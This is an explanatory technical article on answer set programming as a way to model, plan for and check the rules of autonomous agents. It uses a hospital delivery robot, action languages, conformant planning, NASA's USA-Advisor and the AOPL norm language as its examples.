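# Answer set programming as a language for specifying and verifying agent behaviour

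## What answer set programming is and why it suits rules for agents

Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming. The programmer writes the facts and rules of a problem, and a general-purpose program called a solver computes the sets of conclusions that those rules support. Each set, called an *answer set*, represents one solution, such as a schedule, diagnosis or plan. The programmer does not write the procedure that finds it. People have used ASP for scheduling, product configuration and security analysis, and also for agents, which are robots or software that observe their surroundings and choose what to do. An ASP program can describe an agent's world, specify what the agent may, must and must not do, choose among its plans, and check that a plan follows the rules.

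ASP grew out of a narrower question about what "not" should mean in a logic program. *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) defined stable models, which most people now call answer sets. *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1991) then added a second kind of negation so that programs could deal with incomplete information. Lifschitz recalls in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* that sophisticated software for computing answer sets came only years later. Around 1999, researchers began to present ASP as a programming method in its own right.

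### The parts of a program

Our example is a delivery robot in a hospital with five rooms: a pharmacy, a corridor, a ward, a laboratory and a storeroom. One line of code about it is enough to show each part of the language.

| Part | One line of code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | `room(ward).` | The ward is a room. |
| Rule | `reach(Y) :- reach(X), door(X,Y).` | If the robot can reach X and a door leads from X to Y, it can reach Y. |
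| Default negation | `free(R) :- room(R), not occupied(R).` | A room counts as free if the program cannot derive that someone is in it. |
| Strong negation | `-occupied(store).` | The storeroom is definitely not occupied. |
| Choice rule | `{ stop(R) } :- room(R).` | For each room, the robot may stop there or not. |
| Hard constraint | `:- stop(ward), rounds.` | Discard every answer set in which the robot stops in the ward during the doctors' rounds. |
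| Weak constraint | `:~ stop(R), crowded(R). [2@1,R]` | Add a cost of 2, at priority level 1, for each crowded room in which the robot stops. |

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The head of a rule is the part to the left of `:-`, and the body is the part to the right. Words that begin with a capital letter are variables, so a rule that contains them is shorthand for all the rules formed by replacing the variables with actual rooms.

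The expression `not occupied(ward)` holds whenever the program fails to derive `occupied(ward)`, even without evidence that the ward is empty. The strong negation `-occupied(ward)` holds only if some fact or rule yields it. The primer *Answer Set Programming* (Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, 2009) uses John McCarthy's example of a railway crossing to show why this difference matters. An agent that crosses when it has no sign of a train will walk onto the track in ignorance, while an agent whose rule uses strong negation waits until it can prove that no train is coming. Strong negation lets a statement be true, false or unknown. It needs no new mechanism, because one can treat `-occupied(ward)` as a new atom (a basic statement, such as `room(ward)`) and add a constraint that discards any answer set containing both it and `occupied(ward)`.

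Together, the two negations express a default. The rule `open(R) :- room(R), not -open(R).` makes every room open unless the program derives that it is closed. A separate rule, `-open(lab) :- cleaning(lab).`, adds an exception.

The language standard, *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019), defines how weak constraints rank answer sets. The solver adds up the costs of each answer set separately at each priority level and compares the highest level first. A lower level matters only when all the levels above it are tied. So an answer set with cost 0 at level 2 and cost 9 at level 1 beats one with cost 1 at level 2 and cost 0 at level 1. The `R` inside the square brackets is easy to leave out, but it changes the result. The solver counts brackets with identical contents only once, so stopping in two crowded rooms costs 4 with the `R` and only 2 without it.

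### What makes a set of conclusions an answer set

Suppose someone in the ward has requested a delivery and the doctors are on their rounds. The robot's instructions fit in three lines:

```
request.  rounds.
enter :- request, not forbidden.
forbidden :- rounds, not urgent.
```

The robot enters if there is a request and nothing forbids it, and entry is forbidden during rounds unless the delivery is urgent. Someone reading these rules informally will conclude that the robot stays outside. The formal definition must give the same result, and it does so through a procedure in which we guess a set of conclusions and check whether the rules, applied under that guess, produce exactly the same set.

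Let M be any set of atoms. The *reduct* of a program with respect to M is what remains after two deletions:

1. Delete every rule whose body contains `not a` for some atom `a` in M.
2. Delete all the remaining `not` expressions from the other rules.

The reduct contains no negation, so one can start from its facts and apply its rules until nothing new appears. This produces the smallest set of atoms that satisfies the reduct. If that set is exactly M, then M is an answer set. Gelfond and Lifschitz described an answer set M as a set of beliefs that a rational agent could hold given the program, because an agent that uses M to decide which `not` expressions are true can derive exactly M from the rules.

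The ward program has five atoms and therefore 32 candidate sets. An answer set must contain `request` and `rounds`, which are facts, and it cannot contain `urgent`, because no rule has `urgent` in its head. This leaves four candidates.

| M contains the two facts and | Rules left in the reduct | What they add to the facts | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | `enter :- request.` `forbidden :- rounds.` | `enter`, `forbidden` | No |
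| `enter` | `enter :- request.` `forbidden :- rounds.` | `enter`, `forbidden` | No |
| `forbidden` | `forbidden :- rounds.` | `forbidden` | Yes |
| `enter`, `forbidden` | `forbidden :- rounds.` | `forbidden` | No |

The only answer set is {`request`, `rounds`, `forbidden`}, and the robot may not enter.

The candidate set {`request`, `rounds`, `urgent`, `enter`} violates none of the rules, so it would be allowed if they were read as ordinary logical implications. It is not an answer set, because its reduct consists of the two facts and `enter :- request.`, from which `urgent` does not follow. The robot therefore can't get around the ban by assuming that its delivery is urgent, and something in the program has to establish that it is.

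With the fact `urgent.` added, the same set passes the test. The reduct is now the three facts and `enter :- request.`, and its smallest set is {`request`, `rounds`, `urgent`, `enter`}, which matches the guess. The new fact has replaced the conclusion `forbidden` with `enter`, without any change to the existing lines. Logicians call a system *nonmonotonic* if an extra premise can cancel a conclusion, which can never happen in classical logic.

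The definition also rules out circular support. The set {`safe`, `cleared`} satisfies the two rules `safe :- cleared.` and `cleared :- safe.`, but neither atom can be derived without assuming the other, so the only answer set is the empty one.

The ward program has exactly one answer set, and Eiter and colleagues show that this holds for every program in which no atom depends on its own negation through a chain of rules. Once there is such a loop, the number can change. Two routes that each apply in the absence of the other give two answer sets, {`via_lab`} and {`via_store`}:

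```
via_lab :- not via_store.
via_store :- not via_lab.
```

The single rule `wait :- not wait.` has no answer set. If M lacks `wait`, the reduct derives it, and if M contains `wait`, the reduct omits the only rule that could derive it. Longer loops can have the same effect and are harder to spot. For example, three rules in which `a` needs `not b`, `b` needs `not c` and `c` needs `not a` also have no answer set.

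In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz regarded programs with several answer sets, or none, as cases to which their semantics did not apply, because they wanted a single correct answer to each query. ASP as a programming method depends on accepting both cases. A program with several answer sets represents a problem with several solutions, and a program with none represents a problem with no solution. A statement follows from a program under *cautious* reasoning if it holds in every answer set, and under *brave* reasoning if it holds in at least one. Under the standard, every cautious query is true when a program has no answer sets, so a rule set that contradicts itself will pass any test written as a cautious query.

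### Guess and check

Most ASP programs for search problems have the same two-part shape. Choice rules generate candidates, and hard constraints discard the ones that break a requirement. Suppose the robot has to leave two parcels, one of blood samples and one of linen, somewhere overnight:

```
parcel(blood).  parcel(linen).
1 { put(P,R) : room(R) } 1 :- parcel(P).
:- put(P,R), put(Q,R), P != Q.
:- put(P,corridor).
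```

The numbers around the braces require exactly one room for each parcel. With two parcels and five rooms, that makes 25 candidates. The first constraint forbids two parcels in one room, which leaves 20. The second keeps the corridor clear, which leaves the 12 answer sets.

A hard constraint can only remove answer sets, so its effect is easy to predict. Eiter and colleagues explain that constraints are dispensable in theory, because each can be replaced with a rule of the form `bad :- not bad, ...`, where the dots stand for the constraint's body. Whenever that body holds, the rule behaves like `wait :- not wait.`, so the candidate is not an answer set.

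The program describes generating candidates and testing them, but modern solvers discard large groups of candidates together instead of testing each one. They borrow their search methods from solvers for propositional satisfiability (the problem of finding truth values that make a logical formula true).

### Grounding, solving and what they cost

Answer sets are defined for programs without variables, so systems usually work in two stages. A *grounder* replaces the variables with all the relevant constants, and a solver then searches for the answer sets of the resulting program. The system clingo, for instance, runs the grounder gringo and then the solver clasp.

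Programs tend to grow too large during grounding. A rule with *k* variables over *n* constants can have up to *n*<sup>*k*</sup> instances. The constraint against sharing a room has three variables, and with two parcels and five rooms it has 10 useful instances. With 500 parcels and 200 rooms it has about 50 million, all produced before the solver starts. The count grows even faster with a fourth variable. *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem* (2026) tested several systems on a problem of assigning things to cabinets, in which one constraint compares two cabinets and two things. If there were 100 of each and any thing could go in any cabinet, that constraint alone would produce roughly 24.5 million instances.

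This limit matters in practice. *Diminution* (2025) reports that an ASP-based planner would fail in most cases with only a few hundred objects, because grounding takes too long, and *Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics* (2025) counts grounding among the main obstacles to large-scale use in industry. A program for a robot with five rooms is well below the limit, but one that tracks every item in a large hospital could easily exceed it.

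Researchers have tried several ways round the problem:

- Lazy grounding, as in the system Alpha, produces instances during the search as the solver comes to need them.
- Body-decoupled grounding treats the conditions in a rule's body separately, so that the size depends on how many arguments the largest atom has and no longer on how many variables the rule has. Ordinary grounding still does better on short rules, so hybrid systems apply the technique only to the long ones. In the cabinet study the best split applied it to that one constraint.
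- The method that gives *Diminution* its name grounds the program over a chosen subset of the constants. If the subset meets certain conditions, every answer set found this way is part of an answer set of the full program.

Solving time depends on which parts of the language a program uses. For a program without variables or loops through negation, such as the ward program, finding the answer set takes time proportional to the program's length. For variable-free programs in general, deciding whether an answer set exists is NP-complete. A solver can check a proposed answer set quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

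Disjunction raises the complexity by one level of the polynomial hierarchy. A disjunctive rule has alternatives in its head, as in `in(linen,lab) | in(linen,store).`, and an answer set then has to be a minimal set satisfying the reduct, of which there may be several. Checking a proposed answer set means showing that no proper subset of it satisfies the reduct, which is itself as hard as an NP problem. Deciding whether an answer set exists becomes complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine could solve in polynomial time if it could also call on an instant solver for NP problems. The extra complexity does not arise if no two atoms in the same head depend on each other in a loop. Choice rules do not add it either, which is a good reason to prefer them where either kind of rule would work.

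Variables can make the problem exponentially harder in the worst case, because grounding them can produce exponentially many rules. The problem then becomes NEXP-complete (solvable in exponential time on a nondeterministic machine). If terms can nest without limit, as in `next(next(monday))`, it becomes undecidable in general. This is one reason why ASP programs for agents usually fix the number of steps over which they plan.

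### The case for using it on agents

ASP's users most often argue for it because it handles exceptions well. Most rules for behaviour have exceptions, and default negation lets a programmer state the general rule first and the exceptions separately. In their 2018 position paper and survey, *Answer set programming and agents*, Dyoub, Costantini and De Gasperis say that agent designers turned to ASP partly because it can express defaults, causal relations and statements about incomplete knowledge.

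A related advantage is that one can often extend a program without changing its existing lines. If the hospital introduces quarantines, adding the line `forbidden :- quarantine.` to the ward program keeps the robot out of a quarantined ward even when its delivery is urgent. The new line can go anywhere, because the order of rules and conditions doesn't affect the answer sets. In Prolog, an older logic programming language, swapping two conditions in a rule can make the program run forever.

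The advantage has limits, though. Consider a robot that goes either directly or by a detour, and a requirement that something must be logged:

```
detour :- not direct.
direct :- not detour.
logged :- detour.
logged :- not logged.
```

The last line discards any candidate in which nothing else derives `logged`, so the only answer set is {`detour`, `logged`}. Suppose a colleague now adds `logged.` as a fact, thinking it harmless because the program already concludes it. The fact meets the last line's requirement, so {`direct`, `logged`} becomes a second answer set. Eiter and colleagues give this program with letters in place of these names, and advise care whenever atoms depend on negation through loops. Outside such loops, adding a conclusion as a fact changes nothing. Adding a rule is therefore a good approach for layered defaults and exceptions, but considerably riskier for programs that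 make choices.

Designers also value being able to use one description of the domain for several jobs. In the parcel program, the choice rule generates arrangements. To check an arrangement proposed by a person or another program, a designer replaces the choice rule with facts stating that arrangement and sees whether the program has an answer set. A designer can also check the rules themselves by searching for an unwanted outcome. Adding `:- not put(blood,ward).` keeps only the answer sets in which the blood samples spend the night in the ward, and there are three. If that is unacceptable, the designer can add the constraint `:- put(blood,ward).`, and the same search then finds no answer set.

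Dyoub and colleagues describe larger systems built on this principle. In the AAA architecture for autonomous agents, which Marcello Balduccini and Michael Gelfond developed, the modules that plan, notice unexpected observations and explain them all share one domain description. Work by Owen Cliffe and others on institutions translates obligations, permissions and violations into ASP, so that each answer set is a possible history of events under the rules. Dyoub and colleagues see the benefit as closing the gap between the language of the specification and the language of the verification. There is less room for a mistake in translation if nobody has to translate. (A mistake in the shared description will of course affect planning and checking alike.)

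Because the solver's search is complete, finishing without finding an answer set proves that no arrangement of these parcels in these rooms violates the requirement, which sampling could not prove. The proof covers only the finite space that the program describes, with its listed constants and fixed number of steps.

Answer set programming also has practical advantages. The main obstacle to building a workforce management system for the seaport of Gioia Tauro had been the complexity of the requirements, and the developers could edit the rules in a text file and test them on site with the customer. Rules for a hospital robot would presumably need similar conversations with nurses and doctors. Dyoub and colleagues also claim lower development costs than with conventional languages, but they base this on project experience, not controlled comparisons.

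The same paper is sceptical about building a whole agent in ASP. An agent has to react to events, take initiatives and exchange messages, and the paper argues that recomputing answer sets at every step is too rigid for this. It proposes using ASP as a module for planning and commonsense reasoning inside an agent written in a more dynamic language. One of the languages it favours is DALI, which Costantini co-developed, so its choice of host language is not neutral. In its case study, a team of DALI agents explores unknown territory after a disaster, and ASP modules do the planning. However, the paper also reports a complete ASP-based architecture for teams of unmanned aircraft, which it calls the first practical application of its kind. Its objection is to using ASP for the agent's control loop, and largely doesn't apply to using ASP to state and check an agent's rules.

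## Describing the agent's world and its possible actions

The hospital programs so far describe a single moment. A program for a moving robot must also describe how the robot's actions change the world, and ASP programs usually do this by attaching a time step to everything that can change. From here on, the robot's five rooms are the depot, ward, lab, store and hall. They form a ring in that order, so the hall is next to the depot. The robot starts in the depot, carrying a blood sample. At each step it waits or moves to a neighbouring room, and it has to be in the lab at step 3.

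### Fluents, actions and effects

A *fluent* is a property of the world that actions can change, such as the robot's location. In the program below, `holds(F,T)` means that fluent F is true at step T, and `occ(A,T)` means that action A occurs at step T and leads to the state at step T+1. The sign `%` marks a comment.

```
room(depot).  room(ward).  room(lab).  room(store).  room(hall).
next(depot,ward).  next(ward,lab).  next(lab,store).
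next(store,hall).  next(hall,depot).
door(X,Y) :- next(X,Y).
door(X,Y) :- next(Y,X).
time(0..3).
action(wait).
action(go(R)) :- room(R).

% Initial state
holds(in(robot,depot),0).
holds(carrying,0).

% Preconditions
possible(wait,T) :- time(T).
possible(go(Y),T) :- holds(in(robot,X),T), door(X,Y).
:- occ(A,T), not possible(A,T).

% Direct effect
holds(in(robot,R),T+1) :- occ(go(R),T).

% Indirect effects
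holds(in(sample,R),T) :- holds(in(robot,R),T), holds(carrying,T).
-holds(in(X,R),T) :- holds(in(X,S),T), room(R), R != S.
```

The preconditions let the robot wait in any room but move only to a neighbouring one. The only direct effect of moving is that the robot is in the new room at the next step. The last two rules are *static causal laws*, which relate fluents at the same moment. One puts the sample in the robot's room while the robot carries it, and the other prevents anything from being in two rooms at once. The movement rule doesn't mention the sample. If the robot later tows a trolley, the designer can add one static law for the trolley without changing the movement rule.

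### The frame problem and the inertia rule

If the robot goes to the ward at step 0, a solver can derive from these rules that the robot is in the ward at step 1 and no longer in the depot. The solver can't derive that the robot is still carrying the sample, so it can't locate the sample either. If the robot waits instead, no rule derives even the robot's location at step 1.

The *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969, is the difficulty of expressing what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. A full list needs a statement for every fluent that each action leaves unchanged. With 50 actions and 100 fluents, that would be nearly 5,000 statements if each action changes only a few fluents.

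Default negation does this in one rule, plus a mirror image for fluents that are false:

```
% Inertia
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not -holds(F,T+1), T < 3.
-holds(F,T+1) :- -holds(F,T), not holds(F,T+1), T < 3.
```

A fluent that is true now stays true at the next step unless the program derives that it is false at that step. Baral and Gelfond (2005) describe this law of inertia as a default, with every effect of an action as an exception. When the robot moves to the ward, a static law implies that it is not in the depot, which blocks inertia for its old location. No rule makes `carrying` false, so `carrying` persists and the sample arrives in the ward too.

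The rule closely follows a default Raymond Reiter proposed in 1980. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, recalls that it remained untested and suspect for years, until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers vindicated it. Much of the suspicion of such defaults came from an example in Hanks and McDermott's *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), now known as the Yale shooting scenario. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim, who should die. A logic that only keeps unexplained changes to a minimum also allows a second story, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives. Each story has one departure from inertia, so minimising departures doesn't rule out the second.

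An ASP program with the inertia rule allows only the story in which the gun stays loaded and the shot changes the victim's state, because nothing in the program derives that the gun is unloaded.

Inertia, the assumption that a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it, is wrong for some fluents. For example, a bell that should ring for one step would keep ringing until something stopped it. Designers exempt such fluents from inertia and define their values anew at each step.

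### Action languages

Most programs of this kind repeat a few forms of rule. An *action language* provides a short notation for those forms and defines their meaning by a *transition diagram*, a graph whose nodes are states of the world and whose arrows are actions. In a notation close to the language AL, most of the robot's world fits in four lines:

```
go(R) causes in(robot,R)
in(sample,R) if in(robot,R), carrying
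-in(X,R) if in(X,S), R != S
impossible go(R) if in(robot,S), -door(S,R)
```

The description no longer includes time steps or inertia rules, because the language's definition supplies them. The robot can reach five states from its starting state, one for each room, and each has three outgoing arrows in the diagram. A *trajectory* is a path through the diagram, written as a sequence of states and the actions between them.

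The main action languages differ in what they let a designer express:

| Language | What a designer can write |
|---|---|
| A | Direct effects of actions, with conditions. Every fluent obeys inertia. |
| B | The laws of A plus static laws, and therefore indirect effects. |
| C+ | Causal laws in which the designer chooses which fluents obey inertia. A fluent can have many values, so the robot's location can be one fluent with five values. |
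| AL | Static and dynamic laws as in B, conditions that make an action impossible, and several actions at the same step. |

Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2022), in *Answer Set Planning*, a survey of the field, give the definition for B. A state *s* assigns a truth value to every fluent and obeys the static laws. Let *e*(*a*,*s*) be the direct effects of action *a* in state *s*, and let Cl be the operation that adds everything the static laws imply. If *a* is executable in *s*, then *s*′ is a possible next state when

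*s*′ = Cl( *e*(*a*,*s*) ∪ (*s* ∩ *s*′) ).

The intersection *s* ∩ *s*′ contains the values that stayed the same. Each value in the new state *s*′ must therefore be a direct effect, a value carried over from *s*, or a consequence of these under the static laws. Since *s*′ appears on both sides of the equation, one guesses the next state and checks that the equation reproduces it, much as one checks an answer set.

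The equation can have more than one solution. Suppose that at least one of two doors must be open during a fire alarm, and the designer writes this as two static laws: during an alarm, if the east door is shut then the west door is open, and if the west door is shut then the east door is open. If the alarm starts when both are shut, the east door opens in one solution and the west door opens in another. Starting the alarm is therefore nondeterministic although no law mentions chance or choice, and a designer could easily miss this.

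Son and colleagues state a theorem that if a description in B is consistent (every executable action has at least one possible next state), the trajectories that reach a goal in *n* steps correspond exactly to the answer sets of the translated ASP program. A designer who trusts the translation then only has to worry about whether the laws are correct. Balduccini and Gelfond acknowledge in *Model-Based Reasoning for Complex Flight Systems* that only domain experts can establish this for the causal laws.

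An action language also does not specify what the agent should do. Brewka, Strass and Thielscher, in *Declarative Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Knowledge*, point out that languages such as A and C describe a domain's dynamics but cannot express an agent's strategy. Other languages, such as AOPL, can specify which of the possible actions an agent is permitted or obliged to take. ASP itself can express strategies as further rules and constraints added to the translated program.

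### Planning as a search for an answer set

To turn the robot's world into a planner, we add a choice rule for the actions and a constraint for the goal:

```
% Choose one action per step
1 { occ(A,T) : action(A) } 1 :- time(T), T < 3.

% Goal
:- not holds(in(robot,lab),3).
```

With the choice rule alone, the program has 27 answer sets, because the robot has three possible actions at each of three steps. The goal constraint leaves four:

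| Room at step 1 | Room at step 2 | Room at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ward | lab | lab |
| ward | ward | lab |
| depot | ward | lab |
| hall | store | lab |

Three of these plans take the short route through the ward and wait once. The constraint `:- occ(go(ward),T).` forbids the robot from entering the ward, which leaves only the route through the hall and the store.

A failed search rules out plans only for the chosen *horizon*, the number of steps over which the program plans. With a horizon of two steps, the only route to the lab is through the ward, so the ban leaves no answer set. No permitted plan takes two steps, but a longer one can still reach the lab. Planners often start with a short horizon and lengthen it one step at a time until they find a plan.

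The number of trajectories grows quickly with the horizon, reaching about 3.5 billion at 20 steps if there are three possible actions per step. The solver doesn't examine them one by one, but a general-purpose solver doesn't distinguish actions from other atoms or earlier states from later ones. In their survey, Son and colleagues describe experiments in which Martin Gebser and others made the solver work backwards from the goal. This made the search up to a hundred times faster on problems that had a plan. Son and colleagues conclude that ASP planners can match specialised ones when given such guidance. They build ASP planners themselves, but they also acknowledge weaknesses, including grounding and real-valued quantities.

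### When the robot does not know the initial state

So far the program has contained complete information about the starting state. Suppose now that the lab door may be locked, and that the robot can send an `unlock` signal from any room, which leaves the door unlocked whether or not it was locked before. The precondition for entering the lab should be `-holds(locked,T)`. If the designer writes `not holds(locked,T)` instead, the robot will assume the door is unlocked when it doesn't know, like the agent at the railway crossing.

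A choice rule can represent the two possible starting states:

```
1 { holds(locked,0) ; -holds(locked,0) } 1.
```

This isn't enough to produce a reliable plan. Each answer set pairs a plan with one starting state, and the solver can choose any state that makes the plan work. All four routes in the table still count as plans because they succeed if the door is unlocked. Researchers call these *optimistic* plans. A *conformant* or *secure* plan must be executable and reach the goal from every possible starting state.

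If the robot is allowed into the ward, it has two conformant plans with three steps. It can unlock the door before it sets off for the ward, or unlock it from the ward before entering the lab. If the ward is off limits, the route through the hall already takes all three steps and unlocking the door needs a fourth, so no plan is certain to meet the deadline.

The planner dlv<sup>K</sup>, developed by Thomas Eiter and others, finds conformant plans in two stages. One ASP program generates an optimistic plan. Another fixes the plan's actions and searches for a starting state from which the plan fails, either because an action is impossible or because the goal is false at the end. If this second program has no answer set, the plan is secure. Otherwise the planner tries another optimistic plan, and if none remain, no secure plan exists within the horizon. For domains with nondeterministic actions,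 the second program can also search for action outcomes that make the plan fail.

The extra stage reflects the greater difficulty of conformant planning. Even in domains without static laws, deciding whether a conformant plan of polynomially bounded length exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class that also covers disjunctive programs.

A planner called CPASP avoids the second stage by tracking what the robot knows instead of the full set of possible states. It needs only one call to the solver, and every plan it finds is secure. However, it can miss plans because it doesn't reason by cases. If one rule says that pressing a button opens a door when the mains power is on, and another says that it does so when the power is off, then pressing the button works either way, but CPASP can't find this plan unless the robot knows whether the power is on. Son and colleagues report that most planning benchmarks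 meet conditions under which CPASP misses no plans. They also report that grounding often fails on common benchmarks, where even a small instance can have about a thousand possible starting states and need a plan of 50 steps.

Some problems have no conformant plan. The survey gives the example of a security robot that must make sure a window is locked. The robot knows that the window is closed but not whether it is locked, and flipping the lock locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked one. No fixed sequence of actions works in both cases, so the robot has to check the window first and flip the lock only if it is unlocked. Planners for such problems produce plans with branches.

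### The Space Shuttle's reaction control system

The best-known large program of this kind is USA-Advisor, a decision-support system for Space Shuttle flight controllers. Nogueira, Balduccini and colleagues introduced it in *An A-Prolog Decision Support System for the Space Shuttle* (2001); A-Prolog is their name for an ASP language. USA-Advisor plans the operation of the reaction control system, which manoeuvres the Shuttle in orbit. Balduccini, Gelfond and Nogueira report in *Answer Set Based Design of Knowledge Systems* that the reaction control system has 12 tanks, 44 jets, 66 valves, 33 switches and around 160 computer commands.

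Before a manoeuvre, astronauts have to set switches in a sequence that sends fuel and oxidiser to the right jets. They normally look up the sequence in a manual. A stuck switch or leaking valve can make that sequence useless, and there are too many combinations of faults to prepare for them all. Flight controllers then have to devise a new sequence that has no dangerous side effects.

An earlier program, which Gelfond and Watson describe in *On methodology of representing knowledge in dynamic domains*, could check a controller's plan for part of the system. USA-Advisor can also find one. It divides its knowledge into modules:

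- The plumbing module, with about 40 rules, works out which tanks and jets are under pressure.
- The valve control module relates switches and computer commands to valves. It has a basic version for working circuits and a detailed version for faulty ones.
- The circuit theory module, with about 50 rules, models the electrical components. Its authors had developed much of it for another project.
- The planning module has about 20 rules, of which 15 are heuristics.

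The causal laws have the same form as the hospital robot's. Flipping a working switch directly changes only the switch's position. Under the static laws, the valve then moves, propellant flows to each connected point that isn't leaking, and a jet becomes ready to fire once both propellants reach it. One flip can therefore change many fluents, and Balduccini and colleagues doubt that planning languages without static laws could describe this accurately. Unaffected fluents keep their values by inertia, except for those such as leaking, which the program recomputes at every step.

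The basic planner was too slow for a system with more than 200 actions. Because the jets belong to three largely independent subsystems, its designers let the planner choose up to one action for each subsystem at every step. This shortened the plans and in some cases cut the time to find a five-step plan from a few hours to a few seconds. The planner's heuristics are ordinary constraints, such as one that forbids opening a second path to a point that already has pressure.

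Balduccini and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 randomly generated problems with between 3 and 10 mechanical faults and up to 7 electrical ones. The planner increased its horizon from 3 steps to at most 10, with a limit of 10 minutes on each attempt. It took about 11 seconds on average on a Pentium 4 to find a plan or report that there was none, and it exceeded NASA's 20-minute limit only twice.

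The planner found no plan of up to 10 steps for 976 of the problems. The number depended heavily on the faults, ranging from 7 out of 200 problems with three mechanical faults to 177 out of 200 with ten mechanical and three electrical faults. A failed search doesn't quite prove that no plan exists, because the designers acknowledge that splitting the system into subsystems can miss a few rare and undesirable plans.

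These results are good evidence that ASP planning worked on a real engineering model, although the faults were random rather than taken from mission records. The evidence of practical use is weaker. Balduccini and Gelfond wrote that the system was being deployed at United Space Alliance, the company responsible for operating the Shuttle, and the dissertation *Building knowledge systems in A-Prolog* reports that the company had received it. Neither statement shows that controllers relied on the system during a flight.

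The model was useful for diagnosis as well as planning. Balduccini and Gelfond added a module that takes a history of actions and observations and finds the smallest set of faults that would explain them. They didn't have to change the model of the reaction control system, which matters when engineers have already spent considerable effort checking it against the hardware.

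## Writing what the agent may, must and must not do

The hospital robot's planner enforced the ban on the ward with a hard constraint, `:- occ(go(ward),T).`, which discards every trajectory where the robot goes there. A designer can instead write the ban as a *norm*, a statement that an action is permitted, forbidden or obligatory under given conditions. The program then keeps trajectories that break the norm but marks them.

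### Hard constraints and norms

The simplest way to mark a trajectory is to give the constraint a head:

```
broken(ward_ban,T) :- occ(go(ward),T).
```

Without the goal, the robot has 27 trajectories of three steps, and it enters the ward in 14 of them. The constraint removes those 14, leaving 13, while the norm keeps all 27 and adds a `broken` atom to the 14. The difference matters most when no compliant plan exists, such as when the robot has only two steps to reach the lab. The constraint then leaves no answer set, but the norm leaves one plan, marked as breaking the ward ban at step 0, and a dispatcher can decide whether the delivery justifies entering the ward.

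Constraints also work poorly for checking what a robot has already done. Suppose its log shows that it entered the forbidden ward. If we add the log to the program as facts, the constraint leaves no answer set. A log in which the robot jumped straight from the depot to the lab would give the same result, so the output doesn't distinguish a broken rule from a physical impossibility. A rule about what must follow a violation, such as "a robot that has entered the ward must report it", would also be useless, because its condition is not true in any remaining answer set.

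Craven, in *Policies, Norms and Actions*, puts the difference in four words: "Norms regulate, policies regiment." By a policy he means a control that decides whether a requested action happens at all, as when a server refuses a request. A system can depart from its norms, and his framework lets a designer ask whether the policies in force are enough to prevent that. (Other work, including most of what follows, uses "policy" for a set of norms that the agent can break.)

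When the program allows plans that violate norms, a plan that breaks three norms is as much an answer set as one that breaks none, so the solver may return either until the designer adds a way to rank them. Hard constraints are still the right choice for physical limits and for any rule that the planner should never break.

### The norm language AOPL

Writing a `broken` rule by hand for each norm becomes awkward once norms have exceptions. Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL) in 2008 for agents whose world a designer has already described in an action language. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, list its statement forms. Here `e` is a single action and `cond` is a list of conditions, usually on fluents:

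| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `permitted(e) if cond` | The agent may do `e`. |
| `-permitted(e) if cond` | The agent may not do `e`. |
| `obl(e) if cond` | The agent must do `e`. |
| `obl(-e) if cond` | The agent must refrain from `e`. |
| `-obl(e) if cond` | The agent need not do `e`. |
| `d: normally ... if cond` | Any of the statements above, as a default with the label `d`. |
| `prefer(d1,d2)` | Default `d1` overrides default `d2` whenever the condition of `d1` holds. |

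Statements without `normally` are *strict* norms, and those with it are *defeasible*. Strict norms always override the defeasible norms they conflict with, so `prefer` only compares two defeasible norms.

The robot's instructions for the ward need both rules with exceptions and strict rules. During the doctors' rounds, the robot should normally stay out, but it may go in if the sample is urgent. During a quarantine, it must never go in.

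```
ban:  normally -permitted(go(ward)) if rounds
rush: normally permitted(go(ward)) if urgent
prefer(rush,ban)
-permitted(go(ward)) if quarantine
```

AOPL's meaning comes from a translation into ASP, and these four statements become four rules:

```
-permitted(go(ward)) :- rounds, not ab(ban), not permitted(go(ward)).
permitted(go(ward)) :- urgent, not ab(rush), not -permitted(go(ward)).
ab(ban) :- urgent.
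-permitted(go(ward)) :- quarantine.
```

The strict norm translates directly into a rule that applies whenever its condition holds. Each defeasible norm gets two further conditions. The first uses an atom such as `ab(ban)`, which means that the situation is abnormal for the norm `ban`. The preference statement makes this atom true whenever the preferred norm's condition holds. The second condition, the last expression in each rule, blocks the norm if the program derives the opposite conclusion. This is how the quarantine defeats the permission for urgent samples.

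To find out what the norms imply in a given state, one adds the state's fluents as facts and computes the answer sets:

| Facts | Conclusion about `go(ward)` |
|---|---|
| `rounds` | Forbidden |
| `rounds`, `urgent` | Permitted, because `ab(ban)` disables the ban |
| `rounds`, `urgent`, `quarantine` | Forbidden, because the strict norm blocks `rush` |
| none of the three | None |

If the designer leaves out the preference, the ban and the permission block each other when an urgent sample arrives during rounds. The program then has two answer sets, one for each conclusion. If the designer writes both norms as strict, the program derives a contradiction and has no answer set. Designers can search for such faults automatically, as a later section explains.

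In a planner, every atom in these rules gets a time step, and two general rules replace the hand-written marks:

```
broken(A,T) :- occ(A,T), -permitted(A,T).
broken(A,T) :- obl(A,T), not occ(A,T), T < 3.
```

A third rule of the same kind covers duties to refrain. If the rounds last throughout and the sample isn't urgent, the robot still has its four three-step plans for reaching the lab. The three that pass through the ward each contain one `broken` atom, and the plan that goes through the hall and the store contains none.

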